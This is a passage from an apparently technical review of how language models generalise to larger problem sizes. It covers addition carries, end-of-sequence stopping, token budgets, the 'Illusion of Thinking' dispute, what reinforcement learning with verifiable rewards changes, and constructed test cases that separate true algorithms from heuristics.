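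Even with the new layout in training, the models solved almost no real three-digit sums. In the training data, the hundreds digit of an answer was always 0 or 1, because two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so it only showed whether there was a carry from the tens. The models went on treating it that way in three-digit sums, where it can be any digit. For sums with no carry into the hundreds, extra examples aimed at this error raised the share with the top two digits right from 0.02% to 68.9%. The same number of extra examples from the old range had almost no effect.

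Models that got the top digits right usually got the rest of the answer wrong. In the sums just mentioned, they also got both lower digits right in only 4.8% of cases. Training on the lower digits together with the correct upper digits helped most. It raised the two-layer model's accuracy on the three kinds of three-digit sum from 42–50% to 72–75%. In at least 95% of the wrong answers with the top two digits right, the tens digit was the only error. Training on another set of examples, aimed at the tens digit, raised accuracy on sums with a four-digit answer from 66.4% to 82.2%.

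Only some of these faults are compatible with a sound procedure. A model that fails on a new layout may still have the right rule for adding, but one that uses the hundreds digit as a marker for a carry has learned a heuristic that fits all the training sums and fails on longer ones. Shintani could tell the faults apart because each new test added one difficulty and each set of extra examples had a control of the same size. However, the later repairs seem to have used real three-digit sums, so training and test lengths overlapped for the repaired models. The work is by a single author, and larger models may go wrong in a different order.

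### Stopping at the wrong point

A language model ends its answer by producing a special end marker. If no training answer has more than 22 items, the marker always appears by the 23rd position during training, and a model may learn to produce it by then. On a longer problem, it can then carry out each step correctly but stop too soon.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), Newman, Hewitt and colleagues compared networks trained to predict an end-of-sequence (EOS) marker with networks trained without one, making both write answers of the correct length. The networks trained without the marker did better on longer sequences. Learning to predict the marker had therefore harmed more than the networks' ability to stop at the right point, because it also encouraged them to track their position in the sequence.

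A model can also continue past the point where its output should end. In Cheng's thesis on RASP-L, some outputs were wrong only for this reason. Researchers can test the rest of the procedure separately by giving the model the correct output length, as Lake and Baroni did, or by scoring the output only up to that length. Neither method works on every task. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, the number of items to list is itself the answer, so a model that is given the length no longer has to find it.

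### Running out of tokens

A token budget has a similar effect, except that the researcher sets the limit. An unfinished answer scores zero, however many of its steps are right, so a fixed budget lowers scores on larger problems, which need longer answers.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, proposes a way to measure how much of a change in score comes from the budget. It concerns reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. If a model gives one answer per problem within a budget of B tokens, then

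pass@1(B) = fin(B) × rel(B),

where fin(B) is the share of answers that the model finishes and rel(B) is the share of finished answers that are right. Yang calls these finishing and reliability. The change from the base model to the trained model then splits into

F = (fin_RL − fin_base) × rel_RL

and

P = fin_base × (rel_RL − rel_base).

Suppose a base model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right, for a score of 52%. Of the 22 points gained, 19.5 come from finishing more answers and 2.5 from greater reliability. The extra finished answers are also slightly more reliable, and the formula counts this joint effect as finishing. Counting it as reliability instead would give 18 points from finishing and 4 from reliability.

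Yang separates out a further part, called reach, for problems that the trained model can solve and the base model cannot. Let U be the problems on which the base model finishes all eight attempts and gets all of them wrong, and U′ the problems on which the trained model does so. With n problems in total,

reach = (1/n) × (the trained model's scores summed over U − the base model's scores summed over U′).

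Yang makes this subtraction because eight attempts can miss a problem that a model occasionally solves, and this happens to both models. Yang then calculates F and P without the problems in U and adds the subtracted scores back to P, so that F, P and reach sum exactly to the change in pass@1.

Yang applied the split to 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using physics and mathematics problems. The base models all wrote long chains of thought already. With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, they finished only 12–65% of their physics answers and 56–90% of their mathematics answers. At these budgets, changes in finishing made up 82% (interval 77–86%) of the combined size of the changes in finishing and reliability, counting both losses and gains. Training can also lengthen answers. The share of answers that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to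 65%.

The base models made up much of the difference themselves when given more tokens. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the base models at 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the base models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, and the base models rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens.

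When the base models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach did not exceed 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets, but its definition keeps it low. If the base model never solves a problem but leaves at least one attempt unfinished, the trained model's success counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the base models usually finished, and about a third where they often ran out of tokens.

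These problems did not come in graded sizes, so the 82% does not apply to a length test, but the same calculation can be used there. If the share of finished answers falls with problem size while reliability stays the same, the budget explains the drop in performance. Something other than the budget must explain any fall in reliability.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Several of these causes came up in a dispute about how reasoning models fail on large puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models on Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. It did not control the models' training data, so this was not a length-disjoint test, but it raised the same question about what failure on larger problems can show.

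The number of moves grows quickly with size in some of these puzzles. Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. Checkers Jumping with n pieces on each side takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The main experiments compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that use long reasoning with versions that don't. The models had a budget of 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each size. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero.

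Two further findings led Shojaee and colleagues to conclude that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

Critics replied that the test measured how much a model could write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The paper describes these tests as preliminary. The recursive program is also a standard textbook example, so a model could have reproduced it from memory. The models could state a correct procedure,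 but the tests did not check whether they could carry it out.

The token limit explains only the failures on the largest puzzles. At ten tokens a move, a 13-disc solution would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. An 8-disc solution would need only about 2,600, which leaves ample room for reasoning, but the models were already failing at that size. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to 8 discs and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the paper concludes that tokens were not the main constraint.

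Another objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a boat that holds k people, had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for four or more pairs, so every puzzle with more than five pairs was impossible, and failures on those puzzles are no evidence about the models. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

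Sinha and colleagues propose that the models fail because slips compound. They point out that the models begin long solutions correctly, which suggests that the models have the right procedure but make errors in carrying it out. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help, since a model that already has the algorithm gains nothing from being given it. Shojaee and colleagues also see a weakness in following exact steps, but they count it as a limit on reasoning. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what "reasoning" should cover.

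A constant rate of slips does not fit the Tower of Hanoi results well. If a model solved 95% of puzzles with 5 discs, the formula would predict about 66% with 8 discs and 18% with 10. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, almost no solutions were correct from 8 discs upwards. The model made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 discs, but before move 50 with 12. A constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both. Either slips became more frequent on larger puzzles, or the model changed its approach.

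Rare slips are an even less likely explanation for the failures on River Crossing, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule after only about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the puzzle with more than two pairs. If so, the model may have had a usable procedure for Tower of Hanoi but none for River Crossing, in which case its accuracy fell to zero on the two puzzles for different reasons.

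The experiments in this dispute date from 2025, and the problem sizes at which those models failed are a poor guide to where newer models will fail. Even among the models that Sinha and colleagues compared that year, the longest sum a model could handle varied by a factor of 18.

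## What reinforcement learning changes on held-out sizes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise a model's score on problem sizes that its training set did not contain. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned a better procedure or only gives its best guess more consistently. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each training problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because this training strengthens whatever earned the score, whether that was a sound calculation or a lucky guess.

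### Two puzzles with unique solutions

The model that Alam and Rastogi trained on activity scheduling and the longest increasing subsequence was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. A scheduling problem is a table of times such as this one:

| Activity | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | 10:30 |
| 2 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| 3 | 10:45 | 12:30 |
| 4 | 12:00 | 13:30 |
| 5 | 8:15 | 9:30 |

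To find the largest set without overlaps, the standard algorithm first sorts the activities by end time, which gives 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. It then goes down the list and takes every activity that starts no earlier than the last chosen one ends. Here it takes 5, skips 1, takes 2, skips 3 and takes 4. The final number is 3 and the sequence is 5, 2, 4.

Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 problems for each puzzle, with 5 to 16 items, and kept only problems with a single best solution. Half of the prompts included a hint describing the algorithm. The test sets contained 462 scheduling problems and 428 subsequence problems, and no size occurred in both the training and test sets.

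The authors do not say which sizes they held out, though their published code may show this. The only reason they give for the split is "to avoid leakage". If all twelve sizes were equally common, three of them would supply 500 problems, so each test set may cover about three sizes. The results concern unseen sizes, but they measure length generalisation only if the held-out sizes are the largest. The scores are also averages over the whole test set, so they don't show whether accuracy falls as problems grow.

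The researchers compared five rewards.

| Reward | What earns it | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The right final number | Both |
| Answer and format | The right number (0.9) and the requested layout, including written reasoning (0.1) | Subsequences |
| Exact sequence | The right list of items in the right order | Both |
| Prefix | The share of the list that is right before the first mistake, minus 0.1 if the list has the wrong length | Both |
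| Sorting | A written list of all the activities in order of end time | Scheduling |

For the example above, the sequence 5, 2, 3 would earn nothing under the exact reward and 0.67 under the prefix reward.

### Rewarding only the final number

The table gives self-consistency with 256 answers per problem.

| Puzzle | Model | Final number | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Base model | 24% | 0.4% |
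| Scheduling | Answer-only reward | 68% | 34% |
| Scheduling | Exact-sequence reward | 74% | 72% |
| Scheduling | Prefix reward | 75% | 71% |
| Subsequences | Answer-only reward | 58% | 8% |
| Subsequences | Exact-sequence reward | 63% | 42% |
| Subsequences | Prefix reward | 70% | 40% |

Alam and Rastogi use the 58% and 8% as baselines for measuring the gains from sequence rewards on subsequences. For scheduling, their baseline is the answer-only model, and it appears to be the same here.

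The scheduling result is good evidence that the model got better at solving the puzzle. The answer-only reward depends on how many activities the model reports, not which ones it chooses, yet the share of correct sequences rose from almost nothing to a third. Guessing the number from the size of the table would not be enough to list the right activities. Pass@256 for the sequence also rose, from 14% to 64%, while for the final number it fell slightly from the base model's near-perfect score. Some of the base model's failures may have come from answers that ran out of tokens or had the wrong format, so some of the gain may not come from better scheduling.

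A better scheduler does not necessarily use the algorithm, because simpler rules often work. One is to repeatedly take the shortest remaining activity that fits. In the example above, this rule takes 2, then 5, then 4, which is the correct set. It fails on three activities that run from 9:00 to 10:00, 9:50 to 10:10 and 10:05 to 11:00, because it takes the middle one, which overlaps both of the others.

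On subsequences, the model trained with the answer-only reward instead stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates and gave short final answers. It then gave nearly the same answer to a problem every time, so 256 attempts solved hardly more problems than a majority vote. The format reward kept the responses about as long as before, but the reasoning in them did not improve. All the responses contained Python code, compared with 35% for the base model, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Both rewards led to similar accuracy, although the researchers allowed the model with the format reward 7,680 tokens instead of 2,048.

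Because each list has only one best selection, a response with the right number and a different selection can't have got the number by counting a valid selection of that length. It may still have calculated the number rather than guessed it, because an exact method called patience sorting finds the number without finding the selection. The method goes through the list and records, for each length, the smallest value that can end an increasing subsequence of that length. For the list 3, 5, 1, the final records are 1 and 5. There are two records, so the answer is 2, but 1, 5 is not a subsequence because the 1 comes after the 5 in the list.

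The accuracy of the final number gives a better reason to suspect guessing. A model that reliably carried out an exact method would score far above 58%. The score is also below the 61% that the length-only baseline gets on lists of five numbers with a single best selection. Alam and Rastogi do not report the baseline's score on the held-out sizes, which could be higher or lower than 61%. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 58% came from reading the numbers in the list.

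### Rewarding the sequence

Rewarding the sequence improved results on both puzzles. On the subsequence puzzle, the share of correct sequences rose from 8% to 40–42%, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to the reward and not to a fixed limit of the model. The final numbers also improved.

On scheduling, the share of correct sequences roughly doubled, from 34% to 71–72%. Some of this gain may come from listing the activities in the required order. The prompt asks for the chosen activities in order of end time, and the right activities in any other order score zero, so 2, 4, 5 would count as wrong in the example above. Rewarding the exact sequence also teaches the model to follow the ordering instruction.

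Alam and Rastogi then looked for the standard algorithm's sorting step in the models' responses. Many responses began with a list of activities labelled as sorted. The researchers used a program to extract these lists and compare them with the correct order. The lists matched exactly in 0.1% of cases for the base model, 0.4% with the answer-only reward and about 2% with the sequence rewards. The researchers conclude that the written sort does not drive the final schedule.

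This conclusion is reasonable because a model that relied on a wrongly sorted list would make many more mistakes in its schedules. The extraction program has weaknesses. For example, it cuts off the text at words such as "so" and "next", so it would miss the list in "we sort by end time, so the order is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4". But it found lists in more than 84% of the trained models' responses, so missed lists can't account for most of the failures.

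The models may still have used the algorithm. An equivalent method finds the activity that ends first, then the one that ends first among those that start later, and continues until none are left, so it needs no sorted list. In the example, it selects 5, 2 and 4 directly. A transformer could also compare end times internally without writing anything down. Since a correct sequence has to be in order of end time, the models trained with sequence rewards evidently put their chosen activities in the right order on most problems.

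The researchers report a sequence pass@256 of about 60% for these models, but self-consistency of 71–72%. One of these figures needs correcting before anyone builds on the comparison, because pass@256 can't be lower than self-consistency. If the most common answer to a problem is correct, then at least one of the sampled answers is correct.

Rewarding the written sort directly did not help. With this reward alone, the model wrote out a sorted list and stopped scheduling, and its accuracy dropped to almost zero. When the researchers combined it with the answer and sequence rewards, the schedules were as good as with the sequence reward alone, but the written sorting on test problems did not improve. The model recovered from 10 initial updates with the sorting reward, but after 30 it did not learn to schedule even the training problems.

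The hints in the prompts made no significant difference either. A hint would help neither a model that can't follow the algorithm nor one that already uses it.

### What the regression can show

Alam and Rastogi also asked whether simple properties of a list predict a model's numerical answer. They trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict the models' answers from features such as the size of the list, the spread of its values, the share of neighbouring pairs that increase and the longest unbroken increase. They set aside about a quarter of the lists to test the predictions.

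R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average answer.

| Model | R² | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.002 | 2.745 |
| Answer-only reward | 0.741 | 0.269 |
| Exact-sequence reward | 0.781 | 0.289 |
| Prefix reward | 0.841 | 0.227 |
| Answer-and-format reward | 0.867 | 0.209 |

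The researchers suggest that RLVR "amplifies systematic heuristics". But a model that solved every list perfectly should also get a high R², because the features include the records from patience sorting, and the number of those records is the correct answer. The features also include the results of several approximate methods that are often right, such as a greedy search and a search with limited backtracking.

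Alam and Rastogi do not report the obvious control, which is to run the same regression on the correct answers. Their models' scores suggest that predictability and correctness increase together. For the answer-only, exact-sequence and prefix rewards, R² is 0.741, 0.781 and 0.841, and final-number accuracy is 58%, 63% and 70%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the features mainly predict the correct answer.

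The base model's score of zero is also hard to interpret, because the regression uses individual responses. If a model gives different answers to the same list, no property of the list can predict them all. For example, if the correct answers average 4 with a variance of 1, a model that gives the correct answer half the time and a random number from 1 to 16 otherwise would have an R² of at most about 0.02, although it solves at least half the problems on a single attempt. So a score near zero does not show whether the base model had a rule, or what that rule was.

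The regression shows that training made the answers depend much more consistently on the list. Either heuristic amplification or learning the algorithm would produce that result, so accuracy is needed to decide between them. Between 30% and 42% of the most common answers on subsequences were still wrong. With the answer-only reward, the reasoning also disappeared and the sequences were poor. This makes heuristic amplification the more plausible explanation for that model, but whether the base model already used the same heuristic remains untested. For scheduling, the researchers report no such regression, and the sequences could have improved because of a better heuristic or more reliable use of the algorithm.

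### Larger puzzles in Countdown

Countdown is a clearer test of larger sizes, because Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on problems with three or four numbers and tested them on problems with five or six. The reward was 0.9 for a correct expression and 0.1 for the right format. The table shows results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Numbers in the puzzle | Base model, pass@32 | Trained model, pass@32 | Trained model, single attempt | Trained model, all 32 attempts right |
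|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 42% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (in training) | 0% | 93% | 82% | 60% |
| 5 | 2% | 68% | 36% | 13% |
| 6 | 1% | 41% | 10% | 0% |

Larger models did only slightly better. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@32 of 75% on five numbers and 45% on six.

Random guessing over many attempts can't explain these results, because there are about 67,000 ways to fill the patterns for five numbers and only a few of them reach the target. The successes were also unevenly spread. In 32 attempts at each six-number puzzle, the model solved 41% of the puzzles at least once, succeeding on about 24% of its attempts at those, and never solved the rest. If every puzzle had a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have solved about 97% of them. The model had thus learned to solve some kinds of larger puzzle fairly reliably and others hardly at all.

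Countdown can be solved exactly by trying every expression and checking each result. But at 20 tokens an attempt, the limit of 2,048 tokens for five numbers leaves room for only about 100 expressions, so a model that solves such puzzles must be good at choosing which ones to try. It makes these choices by heuristic, but can catch mistakes by calculating the result. In the subsequence puzzle, a model can't tell from the final number alone whether its answer is right.

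To support their claim that structure matters more than length, Park and colleagues measured precision, the share of a model's final answers with a given pattern that were correct. For four-number patterns whose last operation is a division, precision depended on how the numbers were split between the two sides of that division.

| Pattern | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers ÷ one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
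| Two numbers ÷ two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| One number ÷ three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The balanced patterns were easiest. The researchers attribute the difficulty of patterns such as A / (B − C / D) to planning ahead, because the model has to write the division sign before the divisor. To test this, they trained the 3B model to write every operation before its operands, as in div(add(1, 2), 3), so that every pattern required planning. The difference between the two unbalanced kinds then mostly disappeared, but balanced patterns remained easier.

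The 1.5B model learned the four-number patterns in the opposite order when it was trained to imitate correct answers instead of by reinforcement learning, starting with the patterns that were hardest under reinforcement learning. The order of difficulty therefore depends on more than the puzzle itself. After imitation training without written reasoning, pass@32 on five numbers was 33%, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because only the model trained by reinforcement learning had a written search to help it.

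There is good evidence that structure matters, but it does not show that length matters little. Single-attempt accuracy for the 1.5B model fell from 82% with four numbers to 36% with five, a larger difference than any in the table above. Larger puzzles include more deep and unbalanced patterns, which would explain part of the fall, but measuring how much would require comparing puzzles of different sizes with equally deep solutions. The need to plan ahead also seems to matter less for larger models. For subtraction, the 7B model was slightly more precise on patterns that require more planning (86%) than on those that require less (84%).

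The averages also leave out some failed training runs, because Park and colleagues discarded unstable ones. That left two out of three runs for the 1.5B and 3B models. These models often learned to collect the format reward first and stopped reasoning, though in some runs they later started to reason again and then learned the puzzle. Park and colleagues also tested only one run per model on six numbers. Their results therefore show what a model can do when training succeeds rather than what a typical run produces.

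Training was more likely to succeed when the model generated more answers per problem. The untrained 1.5B model gave a correct expression in about 2% of its attempts on three numbers, so the chance of at least one correct answer is about 8% with four answers per problem and about 28% with 16. Success also depended on the training problems. All three runs trained only on four-number puzzles succeeded, but no run succeeded when trained only on three-number puzzles or without the patterns that need the most planning.

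### Dependence on the base model

The same dependence on early success appears in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Each problem describes ten binary variables, with a table that shows how the probability of each variable depends on up to two others. The model has to calculate the probability of one variable when another is observed (association), when another is set to a chosen value (intervention), or if another had been different (counterfactual).

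All the problems in this study have ten variables, and their difficulty depends on how many of those variables affect the answer. That number varies in the same way in training and test. Because the training and test sizes do not differ, the study provides evidence about what RLVR does to a procedure, but not about whether the procedure carries over to new sizes.

To answer a question, the model has to add up probabilities over all possible values of the variables it isn't given. Suppose the ten variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. Writing out every combination of the first nine would take 512 products. If the model instead calculates the probability of the second variable, then the third, and so on, it needs only two products at each step, or 18 in all. This step-by-step algorithm also works for longer chains.

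Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and counted an answer as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true answer. The two larger models improved substantially on association and intervention questions. They used the incremental method more often, especially on questions with many variables, and made fewer errors in setting up the calculation. Before training, the 3B model also tried to write out the calculation but rarely succeeded. After training, it mostly answered without any calculation.

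On counterfactual questions, RLVR did worse than training on the correct answers alone, for every model size. The models did not attempt the standard method, which represents the actual and imagined cases side by side. Explaining this method in the prompt made little difference to their accuracy.

Much of the advantage came from the base model's ability. On association and intervention questions, an untrained 32B model that wrote out its reasoning beat one trained to answer directly. RLVR then improved on this starting point.

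The evidence about methods comes from another language model, o4-mini, which classified 80 responses for each kind of question. One of the researchers checked some of its judgements and agreed with 37 of 40 on the method and 25 of 30 on errors. The changes were large enough to remain even if some responses were misclassified, but the error counts are less certain.

A response can contain a faulty step and still reach the correct final answer. One of the paper's example responses calculates 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51 and gives 0.1112 for the second product instead of 0.1122. The total still rounds to the correct 0.52, so an automatic check of the final answer would give this response full reward.

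### Changes inside the model

A model's written steps are only indirect evidence of how it reaches its answer. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal activity of an open model, OLMo-2-1B, during training. Its developers had published copies saved during RLVR, and Bangera and Gupta tested 13 of them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Between training steps 200 and 2,600, single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

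The researchers inserted mistakes into the early steps of correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and let the model continue. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to detect the mistakes. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a faulty case above a sound one, which is 50% for guessing. When the mistake was an added 3, the score stayed between 80% and 84% in all 13 copies of the model, a variation within the margin of error. Scores for the other two kinds of mistake were similarly flat.

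Another probe classified copies of the model as early or late. It scored 93% on activity at the final answer, but did little better than chance on activity at the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's answers but not the reasoning behind them.

The results are too narrow to support such a broad conclusion. The probes measure whether information about a mistake is present, not whether the model uses it, and a model could improve its procedure without becoming better at detecting inserted mistakes. There was also little improvement to explain, since accuracy rose by 3.3 points and the increase in pass@256 amounts to three of the 128 problems tested. The earliest copy of the model had already had 200 steps of RLVR, so the study can't detect any change before that. The study also didn't use separate problem sizes for training and testing, so it can't show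 whether internal changes accompany success on larger problems.

### Which findings conflict

Reinforcement learning can reduce written reasoning on subsequences and still improve results in Countdown because the rewards differ. A model can often guess the length of a subsequence correctly, so it can get much of the answer-only reward without reasoning. A guess in Countdown almost never gets more than the format reward. This can't be the whole explanation, since the answer in scheduling is also a small number and the model's sequences improved there. But the explanation fits the improvement on subsequences once Alam and Rastogi rewarded the sequence.

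Studies also differ on whether RLVR reduces the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Bangera and Gupta found a slight increase, which they contrast with a decrease found in earlier work on larger models. In the scheduling experiment, both happened in the same model, depending on the measure. With 256 attempts, its success rate fell slightly for the final number and rose by 50 percentage points for the sequence. The base model could reach nearly every final number by varying its guesses, so greater consistency could only lower that score.

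It is less clear whether models that stop reasoning start again with more training. The 3B model in the study by Lu and colleagues did not recover in 7,500 updates, although it wrote 32 answers per problem. In Countdown, some models of 3 billion parameters or fewer did recover. Alam and Rastogi trained for only 120 updates, so they can't rule out a later recovery on subsequences. The causal problems may have been too hard for the 3B model to succeed often enough to recover, but nobody has compared the tasks under the same training settings.

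Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Bangera and Gupta take the second view. The shift towards incremental calculation is compatible with that view, because the larger models sometimes used this method before training. Yang's finding that few gains came from problems the base model could not solve supports it, although Yang's base models had already learned to reason at length.

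The strongest opposing evidence comes from the experiment in which Park and colleagues removed A / B + C and related patterns from training. For each pattern, they sampled 1,024 responses to each of ten puzzles, or 10,240 in all, before and after training. The base model never correctly used A / (B + C) + D on the puzzles built from it, while the trained model did so 619 times. For (A / B + C) / D, the count rose only from 0 to 21. These counts show that the base model's ability was too rare to be of practical use, and that training on other patterns made some of these solutions much more common. They do not prove that the ability was absent, because the base model might have succeeded with many more attempts.

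## Tests that separate the algorithm from a heuristic at the same length

Researchers can also detect a heuristic without making problems larger. They can choose problems of the same size on which the heuristic fails, check the steps a model writes, rename the objects in a problem, or study the model's internal activity. Each test rules out different explanations for a high score.

### A list of ten numbers

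In the longest increasing subsequence puzzle, the following list is a discriminating instance for three heuristics at once:

10 1 9 2 8 3 7 4 5 6

| Rule | How it works on this list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | Finds 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Longest unbroken rise | Finds the longest run of neighbours that keeps increasing, which is 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| Greedy rule | Takes the first number, then each number larger than the last one taken; nothing is larger than 10 | 1 |
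| Length-only baseline | Gives the commonest answer for ten numbers in random order | 4 |

Each of the four rules gives a different answer, so a wrong answer also suggests which rule the model used. A model can produce one of these small numbers by accident, so the test needs many such lists.

Random lists are enough to expose some heuristics. The greedy rule takes every number larger than all those before it. On random lists of ten, it takes 2.9 numbers on average, while the correct answer averages 4.3. The length-only baseline is harder to expose this way because it is right on 44% of random lists.

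The list above is easy to extend. It consists of the numbers 1 to 6 in rising order, with 10, 9, 8 and 7 placed among them in falling order. An increasing subsequence can contain only one of the falling numbers, and no rising number can come after it. The rising numbers are therefore the only longest selection, as long as at least two of them follow the last falling number. With twenty numbers, the same recipe can give this list:

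20 1 2 19 3 4 18 5 6 17 7 16 8 15 9 14 10 13 11 12

The correct answer has doubled to 12, but the longest unbroken rise is still 3 and the greedy rule still gives 1.

A good test set varies the share of rising numbers so that a model can't pass by always answering 60% of the length. It also needs other kinds of lists. Another heuristic starts with the smallest number in the list and repeatedly takes the smallest number to the right of the last one taken. It gives the correct answer on both lists above but fails on 5 6 7 8 9 10 1 2 3 4, where it finds four numbers instead of six.

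The longest-rise rule and the greedy rule both get that last list right, so it can also serve as a control for them. If a model solves lists that a heuristic gets right but fails on equally long lists that the heuristic gets wrong, length can't explain the difference. The regression of answers on input features described in the previous section can suggest which heuristics to test this way.

### Long carries

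*Learning to Execute* (2014) already pointed out that a network could add each column without carrying and be right whenever no carry occurs. Longer random sums expose this rule, because fewer than 1 in 200 random ten-digit sums have no carries. They hardly ever expose the five-column rule, so a researcher has to construct sums with long carries. These are most useful in pairs:

4,444,444,444 + 5,555,555,555 = 9,999,999,999

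4,444,444,444 + 5,555,555,556 = 10,000,000,000

The two problems differ only in their last digit. The five-column rule computes the first digit of the answer from the same digits in both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. If a pair counts as solved only when both answers are right, the rule scores zero. Varying the number of columns that add up to 9 gives carries of different lengths in sums of the same size.

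*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) used this approach to test a simpler heuristic, which predicts the carry from only the next column to the right. It predicts no carry if the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, and a carry of 1 if they add up to 10 or more. If they add up to 9, it guesses. The table shows how often two language models got the first digit of the answer right on 100 sums of each kind.

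| Kind of sum | Example | One-column rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | Right | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | Right | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | Guesses | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, with no carry | 256 + 142 | Guesses | 71% | 86% |

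The models made almost all their errors where the rule can't determine the carry. Carrying was not the difficulty, because the last row involves no carries. But the models did better than the rule. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84% over the last two rows, where guessing or always assuming the same carry would average 50%, so both must have had some information about the units.

Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of random sums, close to the models' scores of 94.6–98.0%. They treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the rule should score about 95%. The results are good evidence that these models have trouble looking ahead, but weaker evidence that they follow this exact rule.

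A third model, Llama-3-8B, was almost perfect on all five kinds of sum. It writes three digits as one token, so it has to work out the whole answer at once. On six-digit sums, which need two tokens, its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry had to pass through a 9 from the second token into the first. A test instance that exposes a weakness in one model may therefore miss the same weakness in another.

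Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, looked for similar errors in larger models from 2025. They gave the models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models often lined up the two numbers wrongly or mishandled a "close carry", where a column adds up to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. These two errors accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

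They then selected sums with exactly 15 close carries. For several models, the number of close carries before the first error was roughly what would be expected if each had the same independent chance of being wrong. Independent errors are compatible with a sound procedure, but if a model worked out each column exactly, there is no obvious reason why errors would be more common for column totals of 9 and 10 than for 4 or 15. The models may instead be estimating whether a column reaches 10.

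Patterns in a model's errors are easy to misread when the test cases are random rather than selected. Jelassi and colleagues report that almost all their models' failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, with at least two in a row. But more than 98% of random 20-digit sums meet both conditions, so most of the correct answers in a random sample would meet them too.

Passing a test of this kind rules out the heuristics it was designed to detect, and a few constructed problems can do this better than thousands of random ones. The model may still be using a heuristic that nobody has thought of. Generating the problems takes almost no computing, and the main difficulty is working out which wrong rules a model might plausibly use. The test is also less informative if similar problems enter the training data, because a model may then learn to handle only carries of the lengths it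 has practised, as the Neural GPU usually did.

### Checking the written steps

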